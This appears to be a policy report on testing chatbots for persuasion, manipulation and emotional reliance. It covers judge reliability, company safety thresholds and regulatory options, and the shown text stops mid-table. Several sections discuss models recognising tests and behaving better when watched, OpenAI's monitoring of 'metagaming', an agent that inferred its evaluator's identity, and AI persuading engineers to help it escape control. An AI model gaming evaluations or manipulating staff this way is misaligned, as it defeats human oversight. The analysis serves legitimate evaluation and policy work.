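OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the model did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18. OpenAI builds such tests from difficult cases, so the scores are not estimates of how often bad replies occur in normal use.

A high score also doesn't show that users won't become reliant on the chatbot. In the month-long British trial, people grew most attached to a moderately friendly chatbot, which might not break any of OpenAI's rules.

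### Do judge models agree with people?

FAR.AI checked its judge against three researchers, who labelled a sample of replies by hand. The judge matched the majority's label 84 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

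Their kappa of 0.66 implies a chance agreement of about 53 per cent:

κ ≈ (0.84 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.66

Kowal and colleagues consider this substantial agreement. Agreement was lower on clearly harmful topics, where accuracy matters most, at 77 per cent with a kappa of 0.55. The researchers deliberately included many unusual cases in the sample, so the judge may do better on a typical set. But it could not reliably grade how strong an attempt was. On a 100-step scale, its scores clustered at certain values, such as 85, regardless of the true strength, so the test uses only two labels.

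The choice of judge can also change the result. When five different models judged the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics, the attempt rate ranged from 56 to 65 per cent. All five rates support the finding that GPT-4o usually made the attempt, but they vary too much to rank two models that score a few points apart.

The two judges differed much more in the AI Security Institute's sycophancy study. On the scale of the study's statistical model, the gap between them was 1.44, almost as large as the 1.56 gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the most and least sycophantic models. If one company used a strict judge and another used a lenient one, comparing their scores could therefore reverse the order of their models. Dubois and colleagues adjusted for the difference between judges, which is possible only when both judges score the same answers.

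Clinicians disagree as well. Those who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so no judge model could match all of them. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 also allow a rough comparison between automated and human ratings:

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies, automated test | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 42% |
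| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 52% |

The falls in the automated test are calculated from OpenAI's scores. On emotional reliance, for example, undesired replies fell from 50 to 3 per cent. The automated and clinician results are only loosely comparable, because the automated test compared the new model with an earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. Both found an improvement, but the clinicians' figures give much less reason to think the problem was nearly solved.

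### Do simulated users behave like people?

There is less evidence on simulated users. A simulated user must at least write plausible messages. To test whether a model changes people's minds or makes them attached to it, the simulated user must also react as a person would, which is much harder to establish. Kowal and colleagues note that researchers widely dispute whether language models can stand in for human thinking. The FAR.AI test avoids this problem by not scoring the simulated user's beliefs.

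Even so, the choice of simulated user affected how the tested model behaved. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user instead of GPT-4o, the tested model's refusals on harmful topics fell from 28 to 19 per cent.

Economides and colleagues accept simulated scenarios and judge models as substitutes before release, but consider it essential to validate them with evidence of what happens to users. Finished trials could provide some of that evidence. For example, researchers could repeat the British persuasion trials with simulated users and check whether the models that were most persuasive to real people were also most persuasive to the simulated ones. If so, testers could use simulations to decide which new models need a trial.

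### When a model recognises a test

All these scores rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, which is a particular problem for measuring propensity. A model that solves a hard problem in a test has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being tested. But a model that treats a simulated lonely user well may do so only because it has recognised the simulation.

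A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a is the share of test conversations that the model recognises, then:

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model encourages isolation in 10 per cent of ordinary conversations with lonely users, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80 per cent of the test conversations, the measured rate is 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent. If the next version detects 95 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent, and the model looks four times safer although its behaviour with users has not changed.

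Models sometimes reason about being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and tracks it in the notes a model writes before answering. This method misses anything the model doesn't write down. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that GPT-6 Astra is reliable in other settings.

Test environments can also reveal that they are tests. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member, despite measures to prevent this. The agent was not being tested for influence, but a simulated conversation could also contain clues, such as a user who explains their problem too neatly.

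Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. FAR.AI's standard instructions tell the model that the conversation is a research study on persuasion. When the researchers removed both that sentence and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of attempted persuasion on harmful topics fell from nearly 100 per cent to 75 per cent. Because the two sentences were removed together, it is unclear which one mattered, but a model may well be more willing to argue for something terrible if it thinks the exercise is research.

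Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building it from real conversations, as OpenAI does for some of its benchmarks. They can also compare test results with usage data after release. Trials with people help too, because participants write like ordinary users, but a model might still recognise an experiment from its instructions.

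## Can a test result decide whether a model is released?

A test result can decide whether a model is released only if someone has agreed beforehand which result is too high and what must happen if a model reaches it. Google DeepMind has set a threshold for manipulation, but without a number. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety policy in 2025, and Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for it. These policies are voluntary. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must define measurable levels of risk for manipulation and hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable, but each company sets its own levels.

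### What a threshold needs

A usable threshold combines a measure, a baseline for comparison, a level that triggers action, and an action that reduces the risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, applies these to cyberattacks. The measure is success at hacking challenges, and the baseline is the time a typical human expert would need. A model reaches the level if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take the expert eight hours. The developer must then protect the model against theft and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. These actions suit the risk because the danger comes from attackers gaining access to the model.

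Influence on people is harder to fit into this scheme because testers can choose among several measures and baselines, and no point on an opinion scale marks where harm begins. Securing a model against theft also does not help customers who are misled by the product in ordinary use.

### Google DeepMind's level without a number

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the concern was that someone could misuse a very persuasive model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

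The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps this level. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The baseline is a world without generative AI. The framework doesn't define "substantially" or "severe" numerically, and Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory because research on it is at an early stage.

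The company also sets an alert threshold to give warning that a model might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. A model that crosses it gets a closer look and a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, the company can still release it, but only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk. That decision must draw on a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough.

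Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than the non-AI baseline, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it did not reach the alert threshold. The company approved its release. Beating the baseline was evidently not enough to trigger action. The framework doesn't state the alert threshold, so its readers can't tell how close the model came to it.

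The same report shows that a company can move its own thresholds. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the new threshold under the revised framework. Google DeepMind considers the new threshold better matched to real-world harm, which may be true, but outsiders have to take its word for it. frontierrisk similarly argues in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework improved in 2026 but still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

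Many effects on users fall outside the threshold. It concerns misuse, so it fits a fraudster's use of the model better than a chatbot that makes its own users dependent. The 2026 version also added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons and the undermining of human control, but not manipulation.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model with more than a medium risk. A high score for persuasion could therefore have stopped a release.

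OpenAI ended that arrangement in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The categories that meet this test are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

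The announcement doesn't identify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It probably isn't "measurable", since researchers have measured persuasion in many trials. The last criterion is more likely, because changes of opinion are usually gradual and can fade. That reasoning applies better to a view on housing policy than to a vote, which people can't change after an election.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks it studies but doesn't yet track. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the original framework.

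OpenAI brought persuasion back in part through a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to show how it meets new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers the EU Code's four risks. It sets three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI's approach "remains exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing models before release.

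There is a good argument for monitoring how a model is used after release. An influence operation may consist of hundreds of accounts, each asking for a harmless-looking post, and a company can see the pattern only when the accounts are active. But monitoring starts after people have seen the content, and it works only where the company can see how people use the model. A trial before release could at least show whether the new model would make such an operation more effective.

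The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of AI companies, urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable and to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. It also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal team that reviews safeguards.

### Anthropic and the effect of competition

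Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It covers manipulation of users only as part of the case that an AI system won't commit sabotage, for which a developer may need evidence that its models aren't prone to deceiving or manipulating people. According to Anthropic's transparency pages, a separate Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025 covers the assessment of harmful manipulation and has a system of tiers.

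| Document | Purpose | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Company safety policy | One exploratory level, with no number |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Voluntary safety policy | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Legal compliance | Included, but without tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary safety policy | No threshold |
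| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal compliance | Included in a system of tiers |

OpenAI and Anthropic each list manipulation as a main risk in the document written for regulators but not in the company's own policy. This is probably because of the EU Code, since California's definition of catastrophic risk largely leaves manipulation out.

All three companies also consider what their rivals do. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case releasing one more adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as relaxing them doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic makes industry-wide recommendations but won't commit to following them if other developers don't, because it thinks a pause by one careful developer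 could let the least careful ones set the pace of AI development.

The British trials showed that small, freely available models can already be made fairly persuasive. A company could therefore nearly always argue that its new model adds little to what is available, even if the total amount of persuasion is growing.

### How the EU Code uses risk tiers

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives test results more formal weight. Signatories must define risk tiers for each of the four listed risks, including harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories may add other measures, such as propensity.

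A company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that users might get around. If the risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. If it isn't, the company must make it acceptable, which can include restricting, withholding or recalling the model, and then assess the risk again.

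Under the Code, a test result can therefore stop a release, but the rules on tiers don't set the threshold. A tier might read "moves average opinion by more than 15 points in one conversation", but the company would choose the 15 itself. Two companies could test equally persuasive models and reach opposite decisions, each following its own framework. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, since the Model Report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable.

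OpenAI's public framework seems to fall short of the Code's requirement for measurable tiers on manipulation, but it is a summary, and the full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more. The Code is more flexible about risks outside the four it names. If a company decided that emotional reliance was a systemic risk, it could use other criteria where tiers were unsuitable. That might help, because reliance depends more on a model's propensities than on its capabilities.

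### One result, three decisions

This example is invented. In a trial with one conversation per person, a new model shifts opinion by 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Its predecessor, which is already on sale, shifts it by 11 points, and a human expert by 8. A regulator is considering three rules.

| Rule | New model (12 points) | Previous model (11 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit: no more than 15 points | Release | Keep on sale |
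| Comparison with humans: no more than the expert's 8 points | Hold back | Withdraw |
| Comparison with the previous model: no more than its 11 points | Hold back | Keep on sale |

The fixed limit is the easiest to apply, and companies know in advance what result they need, but the regulator has to defend the number. Adding a safety margin can also reverse the decision. In the British trials, two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training differed by 3.5 points, so a regulator might subtract that amount from the limit to allow for later changes to the model. The limit would drop from 15 to 11.5 points, and the new model would fail while the old one would still pass.

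Comparing a model's test result with a human expert's makes the result easier to understand, but it ignores scale. An expert who shifts opinion by 8 points might talk to 20 people a day, while a model with the same effect could talk to millions. The comparison also depends on which expert is chosen. A company could pass the test by capping the length of its model's replies, since a model held to roughly human length and speed did no better than coached debaters.

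The comparison with the previous model asks whether the release makes things worse, which is often what a regulator most wants to know. But one point is a small difference to detect. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial would need 9,800 people per group. Suppose the company tests only 1,000 people per group. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, is:

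1 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 625 ÷ 1,000) ≈ −1.2 to 3.2 points

The interval includes zero, so the company could correctly report "no significant increase" and release the model. Accepting that result as grounds for release would give companies an incentive to run small trials. A regulator could instead require the company to show that the increase is below, say, 2 points. The trial with 1,000 people per group would then fail, because its interval extends to 3.2 points. A trial with 9,800 per group would give an interval of about 0.3 to 1.7 points and pass.

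Even that rule would allow the effect to grow slowly. If every new model added one point, the effect would rise from 11 points to 21 over ten releases without any model failing. Adding a fixed limit to the comparison would catch this.

None of the rules covers how the model persuades or what it persuades people of. A model that weakened conspiracy beliefs as much as the one in Costello and colleagues' experiments would fail the comparison with the human expert, although many people would consider it useful. A threshold for manipulation would need a second measure, such as the share of replies with false or frightening claims, to separate that model from one that was equally persuasive but used unfair methods.

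### A month-long trial and a three-week window

Emotional reliance poses a more basic problem, because the result might arrive after the release. Participants in the main trials of reliance used a chatbot for four weeks. Suppose that researchers already have ethical approval and a pool of volunteers, and need only 5 days to enrol them and 7 to analyse the data:

5 + 28 + 7 = 40 days

Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to a model 21 days before release, but participants in the trial would use it for 28 days. The voluntary federal arrangement allows up to 30 days, and the last conversations would still be going on when that time ran out. A 45-day window would leave five days after the trial ended. If the trial found a problem, the developer could perhaps adjust the model in that time, but checking that the change had worked would take another month.

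A late result also wouldn't necessarily delay the launch. According to King & Spalding, Warner's bill doesn't make release depend on the agency finishing its tests, and doesn't specify what happens if 21 days are too few. The daily fine of at least $100,000 is for failing to provide access, not for releasing a model with a bad result.

It would help if a developer started a month-long trial while it was still finishing the model, and it could do so by testing an earlier version. Google DeepMind has tested early in a similar way for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It ran its full set of tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then made limited checks on the final version to see whether anything important had changed.

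Testing an earlier version than the one released is riskier for reliance than for knowledge of chemistry, because a late change in tone can matter a great deal, as OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o showed. The final version would need at least an automated comparison with the trial version, covering warmth, flattery and invitations to keep talking. If the two differed much, the trial would no longer be good evidence about the product.

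### Responses short of blocking release

Holding back a model also withholds its benefits, such as better medical information or programming help, from people it would never have harmed. A company or regulator can often choose a narrower response, which works best if the rule specifies it in advance. Otherwise the company decides case by case, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol's worse score on self-harm.

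Changing the model's behaviour is the most direct remedy when a test identifies what causes the effect. If a chatbot is too relationship-seeking, the developer can train it to stop claiming human experiences or expressing sadness when a user leaves. Samwald and colleagues list changes to behaviour among the possible safeguards. The developer then has to repeat the test that raised the concern, because a change can improve one measure without improving another. For example, a model might use fewer manipulative cues but still change as many people's minds.

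Safeguards against misuse don't address harm from ordinary use. Google DeepMind's options include account moderation, user verification and finding ways that people get round the model's rules. These could stop a fraudster from using a model to deceive pensioners, but they wouldn't help a pensioner who had come to rely on it.

Limiting use by minors is a natural response to emotional reliance. A company could switch off romantic role-play or long-term memory for teenagers but not for adults. Such limits need reliable age checks and do not help isolated adults. They are usually based on caution rather than test results, because the main trials recruited adults.

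Publishing test results would let others, such as schools or health services, apply their own rules and reject a model that its developer considered acceptable. To be useful, a report on manipulation would have to give the size of the effect, its confidence interval, the comparison group and the level that would have triggered action. A table of the most persuasive models would also help anyone planning a covert campaign, but a regulator could receive the full results and publish a less detailed version.

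Staged release suits rare and slow effects, which trials before release can't detect. If a chatbot doubled a monthly risk of 1 in 10,000, releasing it first to 1 million of its 100 million potential users would cause about 100 extra cases in the first month instead of 10,000. Comparing those users' health data with data from a random comparison group of the same size would be enough to detect the increase before everyone else got the model. The company would need to decide beforehand which signs would stop the expansion, and someone outside the company should be able to see those signs. Otherwise, commercial pressure to finish the launch could easily outweigh an ambiguous warning.

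The Code lists expanding access gradually, based on monitoring, as one possible safeguard. This works only while the developer can still withdraw the model. Once a company has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so tests before release matter much more for open models.

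## Do effects on users belong beside weapons and cyber tests?

There is a good case for testing deception and large-scale persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks, because attackers or an AI system itself could cause the same disasters by deceiving or persuading people. Loneliness and emotional reliance are closer to health problems, so a health or consumer regulator would probably handle them better if it could access the products and their usage records. Most of the testing in dispute is voluntary. The British government studies effects on users as research, and American doctors, psychologists and campaigners are asking for rules that Congress has not passed.

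### One disaster or many small harms

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have taken the narrow view in their negotiations, which cover only catastrophic risks and include discussion of a government power to block models that pose them. For chatbots, Cruz has proposed parental controls instead. In April 2026 he and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced a separate bill, the CHATBOT Act, to let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off push notifications. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, calls the bill flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents.

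Chatbots' effects on users are generally less severe than the harm a weapon could do. A pathogen could kill thousands of people before anyone traced its source, whereas a chatbot usually harms one person at a time, and most of the reported harm is much less serious than death.

Supporters of wider testing reply that chatbots reach far more people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the British population. In the previous year, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, including 8 per cent who did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Four per cent of roughly 55 million adults is about 2.2 million people, or between 1.7 and 2.7 million allowing for sampling error.

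These figures measure use, not harm. Most of the 33 per cent used AI in this way less than once a week, and a single chat after a bad day was enough to count. Emotional conversations are also a small share of chatbot use. Wei (2025), a psychiatrist who testified to a House subcommittee, cited Anthropic's estimate that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude serve emotional or psychological needs. The two findings are compatible because the first counts people and the second counts conversations. Someone who asks an assistant for help with work 50 times and talks about a break-up once belongs to the 33 per cent, even though only 2 per cent of their conversations were emotional.

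An invented example shows how reach can make up for a low risk to each person. Suppose one model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. Another has 100 million users and causes one death a year for every 10 million of them:

weapons: 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

chatbot: 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

Equal averages don't settle which risk deserves a test before release. The first model will probably cause no deaths for centuries, and if the attack happens, it will be too late to learn from it. The second causes deaths every year, so investigators may spot the problem and the company can change the product. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. This difference favours testing for weapons before release and monitoring effects on users afterwards.

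But monitoring helps only if someone notices the harm. The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious to many users, whereas a chatbot that slowly drew people away from their friends could go unnoticed for a long time. An update can also reach every user at once, so a mistake may harm many people before anyone has recorded the first cases.

### Reported harm and proven harm

The AI Psychological Research Coalition, which brings together psychologists and campaign groups, argues that the harm is already happening. Its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced the results of its first conference, held at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October. Fairplay (2026), which campaigns on children's use of technology, announced in February that it was joining what appears to be the same coalition under an earlier name.

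SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) quotes Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, which was a partner in the conference, as saying "We are in a public health emergency." She added that even the companies don't understand the psychological damage their products can cause. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped to convene the conference, had surveyed more than 2,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 in one American state. More than half used chatbots, and about two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

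The participants agreed on seven subjects that urgently need research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- emotions and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- knowledge and information
- the development of children and adolescents

Policy, legal and public health groups also committed to developing frameworks for safety testing with psychologists, but this leaves open who should run the tests and whether a bad result should stop a release. Critics could also cite the research list to argue that a field that still needs basic research on dependency may not be ready to set a legal limit on it. Some of the subjects, such as long-term effects on children, don't suit testing before release because the effects take years to appear.

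Other supporters point to evidence from users. Researchers at Stanford (2026) told Canadian policymakers that they had analysed thousands of pages of chat logs from people who reported psychological harm, and that chatbots were too ready to agree with users. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, notes growing reports of delusions, emotional dependence and suicide, especially after long use. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers a paper that links extensive use to psychological harm and suicide.

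A link of this kind doesn't show which came first. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* explains why the causes are hard to separate. In 2023, 18.1 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode, and 40 per cent of those, or about 7 per cent of the age group, received no treatment. Chatbots would therefore have many depressed teenage users even if they had never made anyone depressed. The Stanford logs have the same limits as case reports.

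Ambrose warns policymakers against "moral panic" and wants safeguards aimed at documented harms. The report advises them not to blame sycophancy or repeat the idea that chatbots are addictive. But Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for rules, and wants more funding for research. Some supporters of testing concede that the science is weak. Gausen, who considers the subject urgent, describes the understanding of causal links as "still quite immature".

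If critics demand proof of harm before any testing, supporters can reasonably reply that governments began testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons before anyone had used it to cause an epidemic. Those tests also rely on indirect evidence. In one British study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This result doesn't show that the non-experts could make the virus.

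Critics can reply that waiting for proof is more reckless when the possible harm is a pandemic than when it is a modest rise in loneliness. That is a fair reason to set a lower standard of proof for weapons, but not a reason to avoid studying effects on users, since researchers would use trials to establish causation. Uncertain causation is a much better objection to blocking a model because of a reliance score than to requiring a company to measure reliance.

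### Influence as a step towards other dangers

Gausen argues for testing influence for a different reason, that other dangers may depend on it. She describes a person's compliance as a "weak link" in risks such as loss of control (an AI system acting outside its developer's control) and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). A model that couldn't break through a company's network security might persuade an engineer to approve a file transfer. The AI Security Institute makes the same argument for its guessing game, saying that a system that can read people's intentions and mislead them could use those skills to escape control.

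This argument supports some measurements much better than others.

| What testers measure | Relevance to loss of control | Relevance to users' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can deceive people | Direct: it could hide its actions from staff | Direct: it could defraud them |
| Whether it can get people to take risky actions | Direct: it could obtain access or money | Direct: they could lose savings or health |
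| Whether attached users do what it asks | Plausible, with little evidence so far | Direct |
| Whether users become lonelier | Remote | Direct |

The institute suggests a possible link between loneliness and security, warning that one-sided emotional bonds with AI can leave people open to manipulation. But for loneliness to contribute to loss of control, chatbots would have to make people lonelier, lonely people would have to be easier for an AI to manipulate, and some of them would need access to something the AI could use. The month-long British trial gives little support to the first condition, since a friendlier chatbot made people more attached to it but no lonelier than a distant one did.

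A security test that measured only loneliness would therefore have missed the attachment. A more useful test would measure whether people who had used a warm chatbot for a month were more willing to follow an unwise request from it, keep the request from a colleague, or object when someone tried to switch the chatbot off.

AISI has early evidence on how users react when they lose access to a chatbot. Its researchers studied a Reddit community about Character.AI with around 2.5 million members. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly average, and many users described anxiety, poor sleep or other signs of withdrawal. People complain when any popular service fails, so a comparison with an outage at a games or music service would show how much of the reaction was specific to AI companions. The posts also come from enthusiasts, and some may be jokes. Still, strong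 attachment among users could make a company more reluctant to take a model offline when it had reason to think the model was dangerous.

*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers extreme persuasion of individuals unlikely to be a serious threat for now, because a hostile AI or a malicious user could not count on it to work. It suggests that people who want to reduce AI risks could do more good with other defences. The post is about where to put effort, not what governments should test, but the same reasoning would favour a narrow testing remit for a government team with limited staff.

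Trials in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters weaken this argument only a little. Moving average opinion by 13 points on a policy question is very different from getting one particular engineer to break a security rule. Reliability matters less, however, if the system can try many people. If each of n people has an independent chance p of agreeing, then:

chance that at least one agrees = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

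If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing to help an AI system, a system that could approach 1,000 people would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. If only 50 people had the access it needed, the chance would be about 5 per cent. Anyone who refused would also have a reason to report the attempt. A useful security test would therefore measure how often people report the system as well as how often they comply, and would recruit people with security training rather than only ordinary volunteers.

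The LessWrong post calls for more research on long-term influence and dependency from AI companions, so it doesn't support ignoring effects on users altogether. Because these subjects have the weakest connection to loss of control, the case for studying them has to rest mainly on users' welfare.

### Why companies might not look

The case for outside testing is stronger for emotional reliance than for weapons, if we consider only companies' incentives. An AI company has no commercial reason to want a customer to make a virus, but it may benefit when a customer spends every evening with its chatbot, because regular users are more likely to keep paying or to see advertisements.

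The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, worries about the same conflict of interest. According to Henry's *AI chatbots and mental health*, it wants Congress to strongly discourage advertising in chatbots that offer mental health support and to ban chatbot advertising to minors. It also opposes any way of making money that affects the advice a chatbot gives.

In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies say that AI companies have endangered users and can't be trusted to set the rules for public safety. Their minimum demands concern advanced AI, but the reasoning applies at least as well to companion chatbots, because the income of the companies that make them may depend on the behaviour an independent auditor would look for.

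Prinstein (2025), answering senators' questions for the American Psychological Association, argued that without a mandated way for independent researchers to study AI, knowledge of its long-term effects will always lag behind its use. He applied to AI the principles of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill to open social media companies' data to outside researchers. His proposal would give researchers access to evidence about products already in use, rather than require models to pass a test before release.

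Critics of mandatory testing think other pressures can keep companies careful. Ambrose recommends industry best practices and better parental controls. Lawsuits are another pressure, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" risks.

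An economic argument supports dividing the work this way. A large company can pay damages for one death, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to prevent one. That threat is weaker for a disaster that kills a million people, because no company could pay the damages and there might be no functioning court to order them. Government testing is therefore most needed where damages can't deter a company, which favours putting weapons first.

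Lawsuits work poorly for slow, small harms. A family knows when a child has died and can obtain the child's messages, but a man who has gradually lost touch with his friends may never connect this with his chatbot. Even if he does, proving the connection could cost more than he would win. A company's concern for its reputation is also a weak safeguard, because people tend to rate flattering answers highly and come back for more. Liability could cover much of the severe and visible harm while leaving companies with little reason to look for the rest.

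### What a security body can and can't do well

A small public body has good reasons to limit its work. Testing whether a model can help someone build weapons requires secure premises and staff with access to secret information, while studying users' reliance on a model requires hundreds of volunteers, weeks of contact and ethical approval. A team that tried to do both before every model release might do neither properly. Studying political persuasion could also draw the body into disputes about free speech.

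The AI Security Institute's research agenda gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. Deception and mass persuasion fit this description reasonably well. Emotional reliance may be widespread, but the most advanced models probably don't make it worse. People in the British trial became attached to a freely available model, and a friendly style doesn't require exceptional ability. Testing only the newest frontier models could therefore miss a companion app built on an older or smaller one.

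AISI has nevertheless decided to study emotional dependence. Its *Navigating the uncharted* makes this one of four priorities for a separate team on societal resilience, along with fraud, financial instability and overreliance on AI for critical decisions. The paper argues that government has a unique role in research that might not otherwise happen, and AISI funds outside researchers as well as using its own staff. A security body can therefore support this research without including it in pre-release tests.

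Testing for these effects requires both technical and psychological expertise. Prinstein told senators that treating AI as a purely technological issue overlooks its direct effects on thinking, emotion and behaviour. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* observes that people who understand the harms rarely build the tests, because clinicians and teachers often lack the technical means while engineers lack the background in psychology or medicine. It cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, only 16 per cent of which included any statistical testing. ImpactBench tries to close this gap in expertise by letting specialists submit measures without writing code.

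Britain's institute has partly overcome this problem. It employs social scientists, and its studies of influence have involved nearly 100,000 people. The American centre, CAISI, has instructions to focus on national security, so it would have to build a new team to measure loneliness.

Supporters' best argument for using a security body is that it already has access to the models. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, some before their public release. A health agency would first need to negotiate access, and by the time it did, the models might already have millions of users.

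Early access to a new model is very useful for finding out whether it can deceive people, but a study of reliance also needs the finished product and records of how people use it. A security body has no special advantage in getting either. Center for Humane Technology's *What is AI doing to humans* explains that most evaluations send prompts directly to a model through a programming interface, which leaves out what companies add in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Character.AI offers researchers no such interface.

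### Giving the work to another regulator

The AMA mainly wants other agencies to act. It wants Congress to direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to check whether developers are open enough about what their chatbots are, and to give the FTC power to impose penalties. It also wants federal agencies to develop a new risk-based system for health-related AI, and tests suited to the ages of children who use chatbots. Its chief executive, John Whyte, named emotional dependency among the risks that lack consistent safeguards.

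The AMA wants every chatbot, including general-purpose assistants, to recognise suicidal thoughts reliably. According to SmarterArticles, international experts at a January 2026 workshop held on the World Health Organization's behalf recommended that governments, health systems and industry treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, whatever purpose a product was made for. They also wanted assessments of AI systems to cover mental health and follow long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. These recommendations support wider testing, but they spread the responsibility across several institutions instead of giving it to a security institute.

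Each possible regulator would start with different strengths.

| Type of body | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
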